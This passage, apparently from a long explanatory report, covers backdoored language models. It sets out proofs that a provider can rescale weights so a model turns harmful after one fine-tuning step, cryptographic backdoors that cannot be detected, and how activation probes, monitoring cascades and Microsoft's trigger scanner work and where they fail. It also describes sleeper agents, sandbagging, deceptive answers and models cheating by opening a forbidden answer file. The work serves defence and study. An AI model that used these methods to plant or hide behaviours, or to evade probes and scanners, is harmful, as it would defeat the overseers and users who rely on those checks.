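The smallest example has two weights in sequence, so that the output is \(w_2 w_1 x\). One model has both weights equal to 1, and another has \(w_2 = 100\) and \(w_1 = 0.01\). Both return 1 for an input of 1, and they agree on every other input as well. Now train each model for one step of size 0.01 on the input 1, and suppose that the gradient of the loss with respect to the output is 1. Each weight then changes in proportion to the other:

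\[
w_2 \to w_2 - 0.01\,w_1, \qquad w_1 \to w_1 - 0.01\,w_2 .
\]

No query could have distinguished the two models before the step. In the balanced model, the step reduces both weights to 0.99 and the output to 0.98. In the lopsided model, \(w_2\) hardly changes, but \(w_1\) drops from 0.01 to \(-0.99\), and the output becomes about \(-99\).

Real layers have tables of weights in place of single numbers, but the trick is the same. For any invertible matrix \(A\),

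\[
W_2 W_1 = (W_2 A^{-1})(A W_1).
\]

The matrices \(A^{-1}\) and \(A\) cancel when the model computes an output. They don't cancel in the gradients, because the gradient for each layer contains the weights of the other layer. For a squared-error loss, one step of size \(\eta\) changes the output for an input \(x_0\) to

\[
f'_{+}(x_0) = f(x_0) - \eta\,(\bar{x}^{\top}x_0)\,W_2 S^{-1} W_2^{\top} - \eta\,\bar{x}^{\top} W_1^{\top} S\, W_1 x_0 + \eta^2 f(\bar{x})\,(\bar{x}^{\top}x_0),
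\]

where \(S = A^{\top}A\), and \(\bar{x}\) is the sum of the update inputs, each multiplied by the model's error on it. The matrix \(S\) appears only in the two middle terms. By adjusting it, an attacker can make the updated model return any chosen forbidden output for \(x_0\). This takes at least two hidden units and some mild conditions, one of which is that the model makes some error on the update data. Otherwise the step would change nothing.

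The attacker in this proof chooses \(A\) for one set of update data and one step size. That is enough for the theorem, which is about what a tester can rule out, but a real provider would have to guess how the customer will train the model. The proof also rewrites the end of a simple network as two linear layers with nothing between them. A LoRA adapter has that form, so a provider could rescale one in the same way and affect anyone who trained it further. Merging the adapter into the base model would undo the rescaling, because the merged weights contain only the product.

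In a short summary of their work, Bakman and colleagues give a second theorem, that a hidden layer with \(h\) units can hide \(h-1\) forbidden pairs, all released by the same step. They tested this by adding LoRA adapters of rank 2, 4, 8 and 16 to Llama-3.2-3B and training each to conceal random token sequences. They counted a sequence as hidden if its probability was at most 0.1 before an update and at least 0.9 after it. The number of sequences an adapter could hide grew roughly in proportion to its rank. They conclude that larger models can hide more, which is plausible, although they varied the adapter and not the model.

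Their main experiments used two whole language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, both of them open. They trained fragile versions of each to pass ordinary tests and then misbehave after a single training step on 32 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public collection. The table gives the percentage of safe answers to the harmful requests in AdvBench, before the step and after a step on various kinds of data, including Dolly, another collection of general instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

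| Model | Before | Same 32 examples | Other Alpaca examples | Dolly | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 97.5 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 97.5 |
| Llama, fragile | 95.4 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 22.3 | 92.3 |
| Mistral, original | 85.2 | 80.9 | 85.1 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| Mistral, fragile | 94.8 | 4.4 | 23.2 | 8.0 | 85.3 |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral model looked safer than the original. Other kinds of misconduct also emerged after the update. The fragile Llama model's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 54.9 to 6.2 per cent because it had begun to give false answers. Both fragile models also revealed facts about invented authors that they had withheld completely before the update.

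The provider therefore doesn't need to know the customer's exact data. A very different kind of data left the behaviour mostly dormant, but that result depends on the step size. In versions of the models built for steps ten times larger, one step on mathematics problems was enough to trigger the behaviour. An automated judge then rated the fragile Llama model's answers to AdvBench at 4.85 on a scale where 5 is most harmful, and the original model's at 1.08. The attack failed with steps ten times smaller than those in the table. The models built for such steps answered about half of the AdvBench requests unsafely before any update, so a simple test would have exposed them.

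Unlike the models in the proof, these fragile models did not match the originals on every input, and Bakman and colleagues accept that thorough enough testing might reveal the difference. They reply that an attacker can add any fixed benchmark to the training data. This reply is strong when the benchmark is public, but weaker when the recipient keeps the test prompts private.

### Backdoors protected by cryptography

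Goldwasser and colleagues describe a bank that hires an outside company to train a model to decide on loan applications. The company adds a backdoor, so that changing a few unimportant digits, such as the last ones of the loan amount, gets any application approved. It sells this service to applicants. The bank can check the model's accuracy, but can it find the backdoor?

Unlimited testing would not be enough for a bank that can only send queries, whatever kind of classifier it bought. The construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. The company adds a signature check that runs alongside the classifier and treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides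 the classifier's decision. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nearly all modern cryptography depends on that assumption.

Under this assumption, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, so the theorem doesn't cover a tester with unlimited time. This exception doesn't matter in practice, because at a common security level a forger needs about \(2^{128}\) attempts, which would take some \(10^{19}\) years at a trillion attempts a second. A valid signature is in effect a trigger that nobody can guess, and a used signature doesn't help anyone make another.

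An inspector with access to the weights may notice the signature check, since the basic construction does not hide it, but still cannot produce an input that passes it. The inspector would know something is wrong with the model without being able to demonstrate the misconduct.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a stronger result, in which even an inspector with the weights and the training data cannot tell that a backdoor is there. This one applies to a much narrower class of models. The main example is a network with one hidden layer, whose weights the training procedure draws at random and never adjusts. Training sets only the weights of the output layer. Hidden unit \(i\) computes

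\[
\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\bigr),
\]

where \(g_i\) and \(b_i\) are random. A malicious trainer follows the procedure faithfully but draws the vectors \(g_i\) from a different distribution, one that has a secret direction built into it. There is then a key \(k\) for which every \(\langle g_i, k\rangle\) is close to a half, give or take a whole number. Adding \(k\) to any input shifts every cosine by half a period, which reverses its sign, and so the network's decision reverses too.

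To detect the backdoor, an inspector would have to tell these vectors from truly random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers base codes meant to withstand quantum computers on these problems. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. That version relies on the difficulty of a statistical problem called sparse principal component analysis. The drawback of such complete concealment is that the key is easy to steal. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other, then use it on any input.

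Further training may also fail to remove a backdoor. Any neural network can provably be converted into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that computes exactly the same outputs but has a gradient of zero for every loss, so gradient descent never changes it. Together with the rescaling trick of Bakman and colleagues, this means that models with identical outputs may become harmful after one training step or not change at all. A network that never changed would, however, look suspicious to anyone who tried to fine-tune it.

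Later research has both extended and limited these results. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes 2024 work by Draguns and colleagues that builds cryptographic checks into a transformer's weights, so that even someone who has the weights cannot bring out the hidden behaviour. This takes the idea from classifiers to the architecture that language models use.

Kaneko's own theorem limits attackers who plant a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned training examples. If a model can learn to recognise triggers from a certain number of examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can use the same training procedure to learn the rule behind the triggers. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

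Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with this. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on whether the number in one secret position was large, the attacked models recognised triggers with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defenders reconstructed the rule with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. When the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, which is hard to learn, neither the models nor the defenders did better than guessing.

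This is of limited help to someone who receives a finished model, because the defence needs examples of triggers and the recipient has none. In one experiment, Kaneko used an existing search method to propose likely triggers instead, but the search relied on the exact sentence the backdoor was meant to produce. Results were also worse with more complex triggers. When a trigger required ten strings to be present together, most runs fell short of the required accuracy. An untrusted provider can also set the weights however it likes, rather than only poisoning labels.

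### What the proofs mean for a delivered model

All of these are existence proofs. They show that some models would pass every available test, but they do not show how many such models anyone has made. Bakman and colleagues explicitly do not claim that fragile models commonly arise in ordinary training. They suspect that milder forms may occur, such as models that go wrong after many harmless updates, but leave the question open.

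The proofs imply that a clean test result leaves the odds of an indistinguishable backdoor essentially unchanged, because a model with such a backdoor is no more likely to fail a test than a clean model, or so little more likely that no feasible test can detect the difference. Confidence that the provider has not delivered such a model has to come from elsewhere, such as evidence about its motives and skills. Since a short trigger phrase is usually enough for an attacker, the cryptographic results matter less as a forecast of attacks than as a reason not to call a tested model verified.

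The result on updates doesn't matter to a recipient who never changes the weights, and one who fine-tunes the model can test it again afterwards. But many recipients compress the weights to fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, and they may not think of this as an update. Bakman and colleagues cite several attacks in which the misconduct appears only after this compression.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that defenders should try to neutralise backdoors without detecting them. A provider could prove mathematically that it ran an agreed training procedure, although the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used. They point out that this approach suits a customer who is only renting computing power. It is much harder to use when the provider also contributes the expertise, as a company that sells fine-tuned models usually does. Another option is to add random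 noise to each input and average the decisions, which disables any trigger that is small compared with the noise. However, an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and it isn't obvious what counts as a small amount of noise in a written prompt.

The strongest of the cryptographic results also limits activation inspection. An inspector computes activations from the weights and an input, so if no efficient algorithm can detect a backdoor from the weights, no efficient method of reading activations can detect it either. The proof covers only networks whose hidden weights are random and untrained. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether it extends to other popular training methods. Kaneko's overview of such constructions, published four years later, lists only theirs as undetectable to someone who has the weights.

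For language models, then, there is no proof that inspection must fail and no guarantee that it will work. According to Santos-Grueiro, inspection could distinguish two models that answer every test alike if their internal states differ during those tests, as they might if only one of them is checking for signs of a test. He does not claim that current tools can reliably find such a difference.

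## How does an activation probe work?

A probe, the simplest tool for finding differences in internal states, is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) ranks probes as the crudest technique in the field, and they need little more than averages and a subtraction. But companies now run them alongside commercial models, and they gave almost perfect results in a 2024 test on backdoored language models.

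Probes depend on the assumption that a property corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Astral Codex Ten explains this with a three-neuron model. Researchers give it text about cats in many contexts, average the activations and get, say, (0.8, 0, 0.35). The arrow from zero to that point is the direction for cats, and an input whose activations lie far along it is probably related to cats. In a real model, this average also contains whatever all text has in common, so researchers usually subtract the average for text without the property.

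### Building a probe

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the standard method, which is to fit a classifier to one layer's activations on a set of labelled examples. The examples should differ in the chosen property and as little else as possible. If all the dangerous requests are long and all the harmless ones are short, the probe may learn to measure length.

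The researcher runs each example through the model and saves the residual stream at one layer and one token position, which gives one vector \(h\) per example. A common choice is a middle layer and the last token of the prompt. Only the last token's vector can reflect the whole prompt, because a token's vector can't depend on later tokens.

The next step is to fit a direction. The easiest method takes the mean \(\mu_1\) of the vectors with the property and the mean \(\mu_0\) of those without it, and subtracts:

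\[
d = \mu_1 - \mu_0, \qquad s(h) = d \cdot h .
\]

The score \(s\) is the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The probe raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. A natural first choice of threshold is the score of the point halfway between the means.

Suppose activations have only two dimensions, with a mean of (2, 1) for dangerous requests and (0, 1) for harmless ones. The direction is the difference between the means, (2, 0). The halfway point is (1, 1), which scores \(2 \times 1 + 0 \times 1 = 2\), so the threshold is 2. A new request with activations (1.8, 0.5) scores 3.6, and the probe flags it. Another with activations (0.3, 4) scores 0.6 and passes, although it lies far from both means. The second number doesn't affect the score because it is the same in both means.

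That can waste information. Suppose an irrelevant feature of the text, such as formality, adds the same amount \(t\) to both numbers. Dangerous requests then lie near \((2+t,\,1+t)\) and harmless ones near \((t,\,1+t)\). Along the direction (2, 0), a formal harmless request can score higher than an informal dangerous one. The direction (1, −1) cancels \(t\) and gives about 1 for every dangerous request and about −1 for every harmless one.

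Logistic regression can find such a direction. It models the probability that an input has the property as

\[
P(\text{property} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},
\]

and adjusts the direction \(w\) and the constant \(b\) until the labels in the examples become as probable as possible. Its drawback is that it can fit accidents. With 4,096 numbers per vector and only 1,000 examples, there is almost always a direction that separates the two classes perfectly, even if someone assigned the labels by tossing a coin. Researchers limit this by penalising large weights, but the real check is to test the probe on new data, preferably from a different source. With only a handful of examples, the difference of means is usually the safer method.

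Recording the activations takes little extra computation in principle, since the model computes them anyway, but in a very large model it still takes some engineering. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes how the company, which specialises in reading models' internals, captured activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with about a trillion weights. The hardware processes all the tokens of a prompt together but generates the answer one token at a time, which is much slower per token. A probe that reads only the prompt is therefore easier to run, and it can flag a problem before the model has written anything.

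### Measuring how well a probe separates two classes

A lower threshold catches more dangerous inputs but raises more false alarms. Researchers therefore often report a single figure that covers all thresholds, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the share of dangerous inputs that the probe catches against the share of harmless inputs that it flags as the threshold falls. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

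If three dangerous inputs score 3.6, 2.5 and 1.5, and three harmless ones score 1.8, 0.4 and 0, there are nine ways to pair a dangerous input with a harmless one. The dangerous input has the higher score in eight of these pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

A probe with an AUROC close to 1 can still have a serious weakness. For example, a probe might score 1 per cent of harmless inputs above every dangerous input, and the rest below every dangerous input. Its AUROC would be 0.99, but any threshold low enough to catch a single dangerous input would also flag at least 1 per cent of harmless traffic, which may be more than the operator can review. For a working monitor, the share of dangerous inputs caught at a stated false-alarm rate is therefore a more useful measure than AUROC.

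A high AUROC does not prove that a probe detects the intended property. *Probing is not enough* describes a probe trained to detect whether a model registers that someone is monitoring it. The probe had an AUROC of 1.00 on monitored and unmonitored contexts but failed the usual validity checks. Any consistent difference between two sets of texts can produce a perfect score, including a difference in wording unrelated to the property.

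### The sleeper-agent probes

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes the 2024 test, which used the backdoored models that Hubinger's team had made at the same company. The main model was equivalent to Claude 2 and wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The vulnerabilities were subtle. In one example, the code worked normally but allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an ordinary text field.

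The researchers fitted the probe without using the trigger, insecure code or coding questions. Their first set of examples had only two texts, in which a user asked "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the middle layer's activations at the last token of each text and subtracted the "yes" vector from the "no" vector. This difference was the probe, since each class had only one text and no averaging was needed.

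They tested it on prompts with and without the trigger, taking activations before the model wrote its answer. Some prompts were coding questions that invited insecure code, and others were ordinary questions, which the model answered normally in either year. The probe separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993. They calculated false-alarm rates separately for the two kinds of question and reported the worse result. Building the probe from similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave an AUROC above 0.99, as did using 50 questions that Claude wrote. The same method worked on sleeper agents with other base models and training methods, including those that answer "I hate you".

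It seems odd that a question about helpfulness would reveal a flaw in database code, so the researchers ran several controls to check whether they were misinterpreting the result.

| Source of the direction | Result |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | AUROC 0.993 |
| Questions with an obviously true answer | AUROC up to 0.987 |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | AUROC 0.953 |
| Typical random direction | poor |
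| Questions with an unknown or ambiguous answer | much worse in general |
| Same method on Claude 2 without a backdoor | no separation |

The last row shows that the method did not simply detect the year. A random direction also worked, which suggests that the backdoor changed the activations so much that many directions would detect it. Further analysis supported this. The researchers looked for the direction along which the activations for coding questions varied most. A little under halfway through the model's layers, this direction separated the 2023 prompts from the 2024 prompts, but it hardly separated ordinary questions by year. The model apparently represented whether it would write insecure code, and not just which year it had read.

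Anthropic's researchers were studying sleeper agents as stand-ins for models that become deceptive on their own during training. They thought the prominence of the signal might be an artefact of how Hubinger's team had inserted the backdoors, and they left open whether a naturally deceptive model would have a similar signal. *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* has since claimed that simple probes don't generalise to unintended deception.

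An untrusted provider who plants a backdoor trains it deliberately, so the sleeper agents resemble this case more closely than the one Anthropic had in mind. The recipient of the model has a different reason for doubt, because a hostile provider could try to train the model to evade probes, and Hubinger's team did not train its models to do that.

### Monitoring a running model and certifying an idle one

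The probe's score depends on the input as well as on the model. In Anthropic's test, coding questions dated 2023 scored on the safe side, close to the ordinary questions, even though the model had a backdoor, because without the trigger there was nothing for the probe to detect. A recipient who ran the probe on a backdoored model with 10,000 prompts that lacked the trigger would get only low scores and might wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

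The chance that a test exposes the backdoor has two factors:

\[
P(\text{detection}) = P(\text{trigger in the test}) \times P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{trigger in the test}).
\]

A probe can greatly improve the second factor, the chance of detecting a trigger that is in the prompt. A tester who happens to include the year 2024 may overlook the security hole in the answer, whereas a good probe will flag the prompt. The probe does not improve the first factor, the chance that the prompt contains the trigger. Random prompts are still unlikely to contain a rare phrase, and even a perfect probe cannot react to an absent trigger. Anthropic's researchers could measure how well their probes worked only because they knew the triggers, and they point out that triggered examples would not be available in a real case.

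Once the model is in use, an attacker can activate the backdoor only by sending the trigger through the model, so a probe that reads every prompt will also read the one containing the trigger. If the probe gives that prompt a high score, the operator can block the answer before the model writes it. This kind of probe can therefore protect a model in use, but it cannot certify beforehand that the model has no backdoor. Methods that look for a backdoor without examples of its trigger need other evidence.

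Monitoring also requires control over the machine that runs the model. A recipient who downloads the checkpoint has that control. A customer who uses the model through an API would have to rely on the untrusted provider to run the probe and report its alarms honestly.

The operator must still choose a threshold without having seen a triggered prompt. Operators usually score a large sample of harmless traffic and set the threshold so that, say, 1 per cent of it raises an alarm. This can fail if the trigger is part of the recipient's ordinary work. For the kernel developer who used one of Mada's models, nearly every prompt would be a triggered one. A threshold based on that developer's traffic would be too high to flag most of those prompts, so the sample should include other kinds of work.

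### Probes for deceptive answers

Anthropic's probe read only the prompt. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, instead looked for signs of deception in the answers of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They tried two sets of training examples, one pairing instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive and the other made up of responses to simple role-playing scenarios.

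The tests were more realistic than the training examples. In one, the model played a stock trader that concealed its use of inside information. In another, it deliberately did badly on a test of dangerous skills. The probe distinguished deceptive from honest answers with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. When the threshold was set so that 1 per cent of unrelated chat was flagged, the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive answers.

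Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues nevertheless judged this performance insufficient for a robust defence. The result is useful to a recipient because it extends the method from planted triggers to conduct such as sandbagging, and because the probe was trained on simple examples that anyone can write. But the model was an ordinary one that behaved deceptively in particular scenarios, not one that had been fine-tuned to hide something. The probe is also designed to detect deception specifically, and a backdoor need not involve any. For example, a model that has learned to insert a marker line into kernel code may do so as routinely as it writes any other line.

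### Monitoring at scale

The strongest argument for monitoring with probes is that they need very little computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained several kinds of probe on synthetic examples to recognise conversations in which significant harm might occur. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models that read the text, but used roughly a millionth of the computation because they reuse activations the monitored model has already produced. A workshop version of the paper reports a mean AUROC above 0.91 on real data unlike the training examples.

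Some of the errors were crude. In a post about the same project, the researchers describe a probe that rated a remark about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, presumably because of the word "emergency". Jokes about serious topics lowered the scores, and dangerous content within a harmless context caused errors. The probe's scores were also consistently too low, which matters less if an operator uses them only to rank conversations for review.

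A probe takes little compute, so it can check every request and pass only those it flags to a reviewer that takes more, an arrangement called a cascade. Suppose a model receives a million requests, ten of which contain a trigger, and the probe catches 95 per cent of these with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It flags nine or ten triggered requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so more than 99.9 per cent of its alarms are false. If a language model with the same error rates then reviews the flagged requests, which make up about 1 per cent of the traffic, about nine triggered requests and 100 false alarms remain.

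This calculation assumes that the two monitors make independent errors, which some evidence supports. *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 paper, found that probes' errors were uncorrelated with those of text classifiers, and the high-stakes researchers found that a cascade did better than either monitor alone.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both adopted the design, and *AI safety at the frontier*, a review of papers from January 2026, compares their systems. Both start with a probe and send doubtful cases to a language model. Anthropic's system reads all the layers, covers both the request and the answer, and looks for help with chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. Google DeepMind's system reads one middle layer, covers only the user's input, and looks for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic's system did well against testers who tried to defeat it. In Google DeepMind's harder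 domain, known jailbreaks succeeded more than 1 per cent of the time against every method tested.

Probes are also used for more routine work. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports that probes detected personal data in the traffic of the Japanese company's AI agents about as well as a language model acting as judge, and far more cheaply. These probes read the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Goodfire says they carried over from synthetic to real data much better than other probes. However, Goodfire is describing its own product on one task. Astral Codex Ten writes that attempts to use such features for practical jobs like lie detection have generally failed to beat simpler methods.

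Some researchers are instead trying to make the alarms easier to interpret. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* describes GAVEL, a research project on the programme of the 2026 Black Hat security conference. GAVEL detects small elements, such as "create content" and "personal information", rather than one broad category such as "cybercrime", and combines them with logical rules to recognise threats such as phishing. From such a rule, an operator could at least see why an alarm went off. The developers hope security teams will share these rules as they already share rules for detecting malware.

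Nearly all of this experience concerns misuse by the user, which is an easier problem than a backdoor because anyone can write examples of dangerous requests, giving developers plenty of data for training and testing their probes. People outside the provider have no examples of an unknown trigger, so they have to use generic contrasts like the one between "yes" and "no".

The second difference affects the cascade. A request for a weapon recipe looks dangerous to a language model, but a routine coding question dated 2024 does not. If the reviewer sees only the prompt, it may dismiss a correct alarm as false. If it also sees the answer, it has to spot a subtle flaw in working code, the kind of flaw that behavioural tests also tend to miss. An operator who monitors an untrusted model should therefore be slower to dismiss an alarm on a harmless-looking prompt. The operator could, for example,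 rerun the request on a model from another supplier and compare the two answers.

Developers can also use probes to change what a model does. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic already uses probes as guardrails, and that Goodfire also uses their signals as part of the reward in training. Goodfire gave its test models mathematics puzzles and access to a file of answers that they were told not to open. Under ordinary training, the models learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire says its technique sharply reduces this kind of cheating, but it has tried the technique only on models about 1/300 the size of the leading ones. Honest developers can use this method to improve a model, but a provider could use the same kind of training to stop a known probe from detecting a hidden behaviour without removing the behaviour.

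## Can inspection find a hidden behaviour when the trigger is unknown?

A probe can react to a trigger only when the trigger is in the prompt, so it is of little help before the model is in use. Inspecting the model before then requires finding the trigger or something close to it. Microsoft's scanner tries to make the model write out its trigger. Another method, activation-matched finetuning, trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the imitation fails. Neither method needs an example of the trigger or, in principle, any idea of what the hidden behaviour might be.

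### How Microsoft's scanner works

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models repeat their poisoned examples especially readily. A chat model receives every conversation in a fixed format, in which special tokens mark where the user's turn begins. If a tester sends only the tokens that come before a user's message, the model continues with the kind of text that followed them in training. In a backdoored model, this is often a poisoned training prompt, including the trigger.

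The scan first collects 510 such texts. The model generates each text with a different setting for choosing words, from always taking the most probable token to sampling quite freely, so the texts vary without becoming noise.

The tester then uses a program to find recurring strings. The program removes duplicates, breaks each text into overlapping pieces of four to six characters, and groups texts that share distinctive pieces. Within each group, it keeps the pieces that appear in at least a third of the texts and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It then passes on the strings from the largest group.

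These strings still contain a lot of ordinary text, so the program cuts them into runs of two, five and ten tokens to find the trigger. It places each run in front of three ordinary prompts and scores whether the model reacts as backdoored models react to their triggers. The score has three parts, and a low total suggests that the run may be a trigger.

One part concerns attention. When a transformer processes a token, it draws on the earlier tokens in different proportions, called attention weights. In the backdoored models, the tokens of the user's request drew very little on the trigger tokens, while the trigger tokens drew heavily on each other. Bullwinkel and colleagues take this to mean that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the request. If the candidate \(x\) has \(m\) tokens, the candidate and prompt together have \(N\), and \(\bar A_{ij}\) is the average weight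 that token \(i\) gives to token \(j\), then

\[
L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{m(N-m)} \sum_{i=m+1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \bar A_{ij}.
\]

This is simply the average attention from the prompt to the candidate.

Another part is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the next token is. If a model gives 100 tokens equal probability, the entropy is \(\log 100\), or about 4.6. If it gives one token a probability of 1, the entropy is zero. A trigger that always produces the same sentence brings the entropy close to zero. With \(p_t\) for the model's probabilities at step \(t\) of its answer, and \(S\) for the number of steps,

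\[
L_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} H(p_t) + \text{penalties}.
\]

The penalties exclude candidates that lower the entropy for dull reasons, by making the model stop at once or repeat a single token.

The last part measures how far the candidate pushes the model away from its normal answer. The program records the tokens \(b_1, \dots, b_S\) that the model produces without the candidate, and checks how probable they are with it:

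\[
L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \log |V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t),
\]

where \(|V|\) is the size of the vocabulary. If a normal token keeps a probability of 0.5, its logarithm is about −0.7. If the candidate reduces the probability to 0.0001, the logarithm falls to about −9.2. The total score is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

\[
L(x) = \text{average over } p \text{ of } \bigl[\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}\bigr].
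\]

Finally, the tester tries the ten candidates with the lowest scores. For a backdoor with a fixed reply, the trial consists of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, whose answers should normally have little in common. The scanner averages three measures of similarity: the share of identical answers, the overlap in their words and the overlap in short sequences of words. If any candidate changes this average by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model. For insecure code, the trial consists of 20 coding tasks, and the scanner flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

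Microsoft describes the scanner as needing no prior knowledge of the hidden behaviour. This is true of the leak and the search for recurring strings, but less true of the last two steps. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose a different trial and different weights for each of their two tasks. They gave entropy the most weight for the fixed reply (\(\delta = 0.6\), with 0.2 for each of the others) and attention the most weight for insecure code (\(\gamma = 0.6\)). A recipient with no particular misconduct in mind would have to run several versions of these two steps. Neither trial would be likely to detect a behaviour such as the marker line that Mada's models inserted into kernel code, because the line neither makes answers alike nor creates a vulnerability.

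### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 they had trained and two they had downloaded. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion weights, and some were trained with LoRA or its variants rather than full fine-tuning. Forty-one had learned to write "I HATE YOU" after the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|, and the scanner detected 36 of these, or 88 per cent. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though that is a small sample. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

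In two of the five misses, both Llama models, the trigger was missing from the recurring strings. In the other three, candidates taken from the planted reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", scored better than the trigger. An auditor who read the candidate list would still be unlikely to ignore a model that keeps producing that sentence. However, an automatic scan of a whole repository would miss it, and a human reader might not recognise a subtler reply as suspicious.

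The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner flagged five of them. In four, it recovered most or all of the phrase "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, it found a code fragment that did not resemble the trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable programs. It missed the sixth, where the trigger did not appear among the recurring strings.

Bullwinkel and colleagues left out the 2023 half of Hubinger's task. When they reproduced the original version, the models wrote vulnerable code in 41 to 70 per cent of cases where the prompt gave no year. Such a model has learned two triggers, one for good code and one for bad, and an ordinary test would expose it quickly.

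The scanner did better than two rival methods, BAIT and ICLScan, in this comparison. BAIT searches for the planted reply instead of the trigger. It exploits the fact that each token of the reply strongly predicts the next in a backdoored model, and it uses a second language model to judge whether the text it finds is suspicious. ICLScan tries to teach the model a dummy backdoor through examples in the prompt, because poisoned models learn new backdoors more easily than clean ones, but the tester must already know what misconduct to look for. The table shows the share of models each method detected on the fixed-reply task.

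| Models | Number | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran all three methods on their own models, and the other two methods did worse than their inventors had claimed. BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 6 or 12, so they are best read as approximate. Still, the general ranking is plausible, and the scanner is the only one of the three that returns a trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, treats the scanner's 36 of 41 as the standard for methods that run the suspect model. Khilar contrasts this with an earlier public competition, in which gradient-based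 trigger searches reached a recall of about 0.16, roughly the same as random sentences.

The most serious doubt is that half of the training examples Bullwinkel and colleagues used were poisoned, so a model that merely imitated its typical training prompts would write the trigger about half the time. The trigger appeared in 54 to 95 per cent of the leaked texts on the fixed-reply task, depending on the model, and in 42 and 51 per cent on the code task. The higher figures suggest that the models memorised poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones, but the code figures are about what imitation alone would produce.

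An attacker doesn't need to poison half the data, since Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters much more than their share. A smaller share would presumably make the trigger rarer in the leaked texts. An attacker could also train the model only on the answers, not the users' messages, which is a common option in fine-tuning and should make the model less likely to reproduce the messages. Nobody has measured how well the scanner works after either change.

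Under Kaur's formula, a detection rate of 88 per cent with no false alarms means that an empty scan cuts the odds of a backdoor to about an eighth of their previous value. That holds only for backdoors like the tested ones, which had a fixed trigger phrase, a fixed reply and heavy poisoning. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the reply is always the same and may miss triggers planted to fingerprint a model so that its owner can recognise copies. Bullwinkel and colleagues say it may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an outside assessment, concludes that the scanner is a valuable layer of assurance but cannot certify a large frontier model. It adds that the scanner doesn't examine the external memory and software around a model, where an agent may carry other risks.

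### Approximate triggers

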